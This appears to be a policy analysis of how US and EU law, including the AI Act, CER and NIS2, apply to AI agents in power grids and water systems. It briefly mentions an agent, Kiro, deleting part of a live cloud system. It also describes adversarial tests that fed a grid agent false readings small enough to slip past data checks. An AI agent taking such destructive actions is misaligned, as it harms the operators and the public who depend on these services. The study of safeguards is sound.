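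In a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues argue that AI in critical infrastructure should meet the established standards and practices that make other technology resilient. They apply lessons from earlier technologies in their recommendations to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies. They want these groups to act faster, while companies are still investing heavily in AI, because that money and momentum can support the cost of safeguards.

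The argument about timing is persuasive for safeguards such as spare controls and manual procedures, which are much easier to keep than to rebuild. It is weaker for detailed technical rules. Few utilities have disclosed using AI to control equipment directly, so regulators have little experience to base such rules on.

### Is voluntary guidance enough?

The US already has binding rules for some infrastructure. Companies that run the main power grid must meet reliability and cybersecurity standards or risk large fines. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency also told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations sued. These rules cover reliability and security in general, so a utility can comply with them and still have no tested way to run without its AI.

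Supporters of voluntary guidance can point to how quickly AI changes and how much plants differ. Agencies can revise guidance within months, while a bad law may last for years. A law that required human approval for every AI action could have made an event like the Iberian blackout worse. Operators also have reasons to act without a law, since outages are expensive and embarrassing. Geller (2026) reports in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* that on 25 November 2026 a trade group for infrastructure operators urged chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test their response and recovery.

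Guidance can also gain legal force indirectly. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks NIST's Cyber AI Profile could become a benchmark for regulators and for people who sue after a failure (*NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, 2026). In its note on the May guidance about agents, the firm advises companies to keep records of how they reduced the risks (*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, 2026). But a court can apply such a benchmark only after something has gone wrong, and it needs evidence of what the AI did.

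The main argument for binding rules is that a company may not pay the full cost of a failure. Suppose an agent without a tested fallback saves a utility $1 million a year, but has a one in 50 chance each year of causing an outage that costs the utility $5 million and its customers $100 million. The utility's expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the agent looks like an excellent investment. With customers' losses included, the expected loss is $2.1 million a year, more than twice the saving. A well-run utility could therefore choose to use the agent even after counting every cost it would pay itself.

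Voluntary guidance also leaves governments without information. New York's regulator couldn't tell how much AI the state's utilities were using until it ordered them to file an inventory, and Waymo published its total number of stoppages only after California's regulator demanded answers. The nine agencies also recommend an inventory, but operators don't have to send it to them.

Small utilities may want to follow the advice but lack the staff to do so. They need outside help, and some of it is disappearing. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reports that CISA is rolling back services that support critical infrastructure. Such cuts weaken the case for relying on voluntary action, though a new law without funding would be just as hard for a small utility to follow.

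Proposals for Congress have started to appear. *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, an opinion column in HSToday, compares AI in power and transport with nuclear plants and aviation, and calls for standards, mandatory reporting and enforcement. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration in November 2026 (*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*). Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* does not assume that Congress will regulate, but explains how to choose priorities if it does.

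Some of the nine agencies' demands would work better as law than others. Without having to choose a technology, a regulator can check whether a utility has an inventory of its AI, keeps separate logs, reports failures and can run without the AI. "Limit active control" is too vague to enforce, and a stricter version could forbid useful automation. The ability to run without AI is the most valuable requirement. It is also the easiest to demonstrate, because an inspector can ask the utility to switch the agent off for a day and observe the result. Many small water companies would need funding for extra staff that day.

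## European law on AI in critical infrastructure

The European Union has made some of these demands legally binding. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products. Two directives from 2022 regulate the organisations that run infrastructure, whether or not they use AI. The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive is mainly about keeping services running, and the NIS2 Directive is about cybersecurity.

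Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), a system can qualify through product law, for example as a safety component of a lift that needs an independent assessment, or through the list of uses in the Act's Annex III. Point 2 of that list covers AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

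### What counts as a safety component

The EU rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026, through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, determines the intended purpose.

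A system that only optimises performance or automates routine work doesn't normally count as a safety component, but it does if its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception matters because providers write their own statements of purpose. If a company sold dosing software like K-water's in Europe and said its purpose was to save chemicals, the software would probably still count as a safety component, because a badly wrong dose could make people ill.

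Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the original Act, supports the opposite conclusion. It describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. Read literally, this includes an alarm that monitors the dosing software but not the dosing software itself, which does part of the plant's main work. Recitals can't override a law's articles, so the test based on failure should prevail, though no court has yet ruled on the point.

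The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to settle such questions, but their examples use the recital's idea both for and against classifying a system as high-risk. The Commission counts software that detects heavy loads on weak bridges as high-risk, and notes that operators could manage the bridges without it. It then gives nearly the same fact about a traffic-analysis tool as a reason not to count it as high-risk.

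Under the draft, a system also falls under point 2 only if a government has designated its operator as a critical entity under the CER Directive, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. If two water utilities installed the same pump controller and only one had been designated, only that utility would have a high-risk system. A designated utility doesn't have to tell its supplier about the designation and can instead write high-risk compliance into the contract.

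### A pump controller, a forecaster and a grid agent

An AI pump controller that prevents overpressure is the easiest case to classify. Its purpose is to stop pipes from bursting, and the Commission lists an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk. A controller that only follows a fixed rule written by an engineer isn't an AI system under the AI Act, so the Act doesn't cover it, even if it does the same job.

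Software that forecasts demand usually falls outside the definition too. The Commission's example is software that forecasts demand to optimise the grid while other systems handle safety. It takes the same view of software that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. It accepts that a wrong forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but considers the link between the forecast and any harm to be indirect. This is a generous reading. The Commission published the draft almost ten weeks before the amended definition took effect, and the final version may have to explain how the failure test applies to such software.

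An agent that recommends switching on the grid is the hardest case. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, call this a high-risk task, even though a human dispatcher decides whether to accept each recommendation. The Commission's examples fall on both sides:

- Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns is high-risk.
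- Software that warns the control centre of a likely outage, so that an operator can switch loads, is not high-risk because it is only one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself.

A switching agent resembles both. If its provider sells it as a way to prevent dangerous overloads, it probably has a safety function. If the provider sells it as a way to cut redispatch costs, whether it has one depends on what would happen if it failed. The case for calling it high-risk is much stronger if it can operate switches itself. The draft similarly classifies software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that only provides traffic analysis.

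Adding a verifier could change whether an agent is high-risk under the Act. McCann FitzGerald's list of safety functions includes supervising another system that performs a safety function, and preventing physical harm by directly protecting the infrastructure. A verifier that uses a learned model would therefore probably be high-risk, while the agent it checks might not be, because the verifier handles safety. If the verifier uses only fixed rules, perhaps neither would be high-risk. This gives providers a useful reason to build independent checks, but it also makes safety depend heavily on a component that the Act may not cover.

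### What providers and operators must do

Under the Act, the infrastructure operator is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The table shows who has each of the main duties.

| Duty | Provider | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks and reduce them throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if it may be dangerous |
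| Logging | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained people who have the authority to do so |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Achieve an appropriate level and state the accuracy in the instructions | Make sure that any input data it controls are suitable |
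| Conformity assessment | Check the system against the Act before selling it, and sign a declaration | None |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the national authority | Tell the provider immediately, then the authority |

A utility that builds its own agent is both its provider and its operator. A utility can also become a provider by changing a product's purpose, for example by using a general-purpose language model to recommend switching operations. The Omnibus then requires the original supplier to help the utility, including by disclosing known failure modes, unless the supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

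Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. A person doesn't have to approve every action, so bounded autonomy can comply. The design must also help the people overseeing the system stay aware of automation bias, and let them stop the system in a safe state. Stopping an agent that runs a grid isn't enough, however, because somebody still has to run the network. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness but doesn't require them.

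Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure, such as an agent that runs a power grid, carry out their own conformity assessments. Among the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, only biometric systems such as face recognition can require an independent assessment body, as the European Union's amendments confirm. National authorities can ask for the provider's documents and investigate later. They also supervise infrastructure systems that an AI company builds on its own general-purpose model, although the Commission's AI Office generally supervises other systems built this way.

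### Dates, guidelines and standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days before that date the Omnibus postponed them.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, including infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

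Older privately owned systems may never have to comply. The Act covers a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, and the exemption extends to new copies of the same model. A vendor that sells its first grid agent in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies for years without complying. Infrastructure equipment often lasts for decades, so the exemption could matter more here than in most industries. It is also unclear whether retraining an agent on new data counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, an exempt agent could eventually behave quite differently from the version first sold.

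The Commission's classification guidelines are also late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that they were due on 2 February 2026 and that the delay helped the Omnibus pass quickly. The draft appeared on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, which it does not seem to have adopted yet. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explains in the part on general principles.

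Harmonised standards are more important for engineers. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard yet for how robust an agent must be.

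### What the CER Directive and NIS2 add

The CER Directive defines resilience much as engineers do, as the ability to prevent, resist, absorb and recover from an incident. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. Each entity must assess its risks, including floods and sabotage, within nine months of learning of its designation and at least every four years after that. It must then take proportionate measures to protect its sites, limit the damage from incidents and restore service.

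The directive has no chapter on AI, but an agent that staff can't do without is a risk to continuity like any other. A regulator could reasonably ask how a water utility would run for a week without its dosing software. The directive therefore comes closer to requiring a tested fallback than the AI Act does.

The NIS2 Directive mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, and critical entities of any size. They must control access to their systems, manage backups and handle security weaknesses in the products and services they buy. For an AI agent, this means limiting its permissions, checking its supplier and protecting the data it reads. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be liable for failures.

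The three laws cover some of each other's gaps, as the case of cloud providers shows. In the Commission's draft, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a data centre is high-risk, but software that optimises the network is not. An agent like Kiro, which deleted part of a live cloud system, would therefore probably fall outside point 2. The CER Directive's duties also mostly exclude digital infrastructure. NIS2 does cover cloud providers, so it would be the main law of the three to apply.

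Both directives depend on national laws, so details such as reporting thresholds differ between countries. A small water company may fall outside both directives and the AI Act's critical-entity condition. This is a weakness, because a wrong dose at a small company affects fewer people but can make them just as ill.

### One outage under three laws

Suppose that in January 2029, a faulty meter shows a heavily loaded power line as nearly empty. An agent recommends moving more power onto the line, and the operator on duty accepts within seconds. The line overloads and disconnects, and 40,000 people lose electricity for three hours. The grid company is a critical entity, the agent is a new high-risk system from an outside vendor, and there was no attack.

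| Law | When a report is due | Who reports | Deadline after learning of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The system led to a "serious incident" | Vendor, after word from the grid company | 15 days at most, 10 after a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure |
| CER Directive | The incident significantly disrupts the service, or could | Grid company | 24 hours, with a detailed report within a month |
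| NIS2 | A significant incident compromises data or digital services | Grid company | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later |

The outage might not count as a serious incident under the AI Act. Disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, and the power came back after three hours. The outage would count if someone died because their home ventilator ran out of battery, or if the overload seriously damaged property. A near miss would not count, although it might reveal the same defect.

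The vendor's risk assessment should still have covered a false reading, because meters fail often, and the logs should show what the agent received and recommended. The grid company has to show that the operator was trained and had the means to check the recommendation. The operator accepted it within seconds, which suggests that there was little human oversight in practice. If the company has reason to think the agent is still dangerous, it must suspend the agent and tell the vendor and the authority.

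Under the CER Directive, the number of people affected, the length of the outage and the area it covered determine whether the company must report it. Whether the agent or the operator was at fault matters less. Once the company reports, the regulator can ask why restoring power took three hours and whether the staff could switch the network without the agent.

NIS2 probably applies even without an attacker, because the false reading compromised the integrity of the data. In its first warning, the company must say whether it suspects a malicious act, which may be hard to know within a day. If every reading had been correct and the agent had simply made a bad choice, it is doubtful that anything NIS2 protects would have been compromised, and the same outage might not have to be reported under that law.

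If the vendor broke its duties under the AI Act, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of the three laws provides compensation for the customers. The customers would have to rely on their contracts, national law or the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Robustness without a pass mark

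Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no minimum and no way to measure it. It also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but provides no way to measure recovery. Tjhay and colleagues designed their tests partly because the Act lacks methods for assessing robustness and resilience.

The grid agent tested by Tjhay and colleagues lasted far longer under random faults than under a trained adversary, so a provider could test only with random faults and report the better figure. But Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause mistakes, so leaving out the adversary would be hard to defend. The provider would still choose how strong to make the adversary. Tjhay and colleagues limited their subtler attacks to changes of 10% in a reading, because earlier research had found that a grid's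 usual data checks can't detect changes up to that size. With a limit of 2%, the agent might have looked much safer.

The provider also sets the threshold and decides whether its agent meets it. An authority may disagree later, but probably only after a complaint or accident draws its attention.

There are good reasons to leave numbers out of the law. Survival time is meaningless for a chlorine controller and can mislead even for a grid agent. If Parliament had set a number in 2024, it would have fixed a poor measure and then struggled to change it. European product law has long set general requirements in legislation and left the details to standards, which engineers can revise more easily. This approach also requires providers to justify their choices in writing, whereas a fixed pass mark would encourage them to aim just above it.

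This defence is persuasive only if the standards are issued, and the main one for robustness hasn't been. When it is, it may still leave providers to choose and justify their own threshold, as the draft international standard on statistical testing does. A reasonable compromise would be to require the same published tests for every grid agent, including tests against a specified adversary, and disclosure of the results to buyers. Grid companies could then compare products before anyone agrees on a pass mark.

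### When each system complies

The AI Act assesses systems one at a time. Ghoroghi argues that making each agent safe in isolation does not settle what happens when safe agents interact, or who is accountable for a harmful result that no single agent chose.

Suppose two neighbouring grid companies use agents from different vendors, and both agents can operate switches. When a line in the first network nears its limit, the first agent moves 40 MW onto the second network. That brings a line there to its limit, so the second agent sends the 40 MW back. The exchange repeats until a switch wears out or a line disconnects. Both agents had passed their vendors' tests, which used a simulated neighbour that never reacted. After the outage, both vendors can show that their product worked as documented.

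The Act partly addresses this. Article 15 mentions faults that arise from interaction with other systems, and Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems, where relevant, once a product is in use. These provisions are difficult to apply because neither vendor can inspect the other's agent, and neither has authority over both networks.

Supporters of separate assessment can reply that it makes someone responsible for every product. Testing every combination in advance is also infeasible for more than a handful of products, since twenty systems form 190 pairs and more than a million larger groups, and any update changes many of them. A vendor can't know which other products a customer will install, but the grid company can. The grid company already has to keep its network stable whatever is connected to it, and the CER Directive requires it to assess how far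 it depends on other sectors.

That argument is strong for making the grid company responsible within its own network, but weaker at the border between two networks, where each company might assume that the other's agent will not act. A risk assessment every four years is also too slow for software that may change every month. Regulators could close most of this gap without assessing every combination of agents. They could require neighbouring companies to run their agents together in a shared simulation before either agent may operate switches on its own, and again after major updates. Vendors could supply sealed copies that run without revealing how they work.
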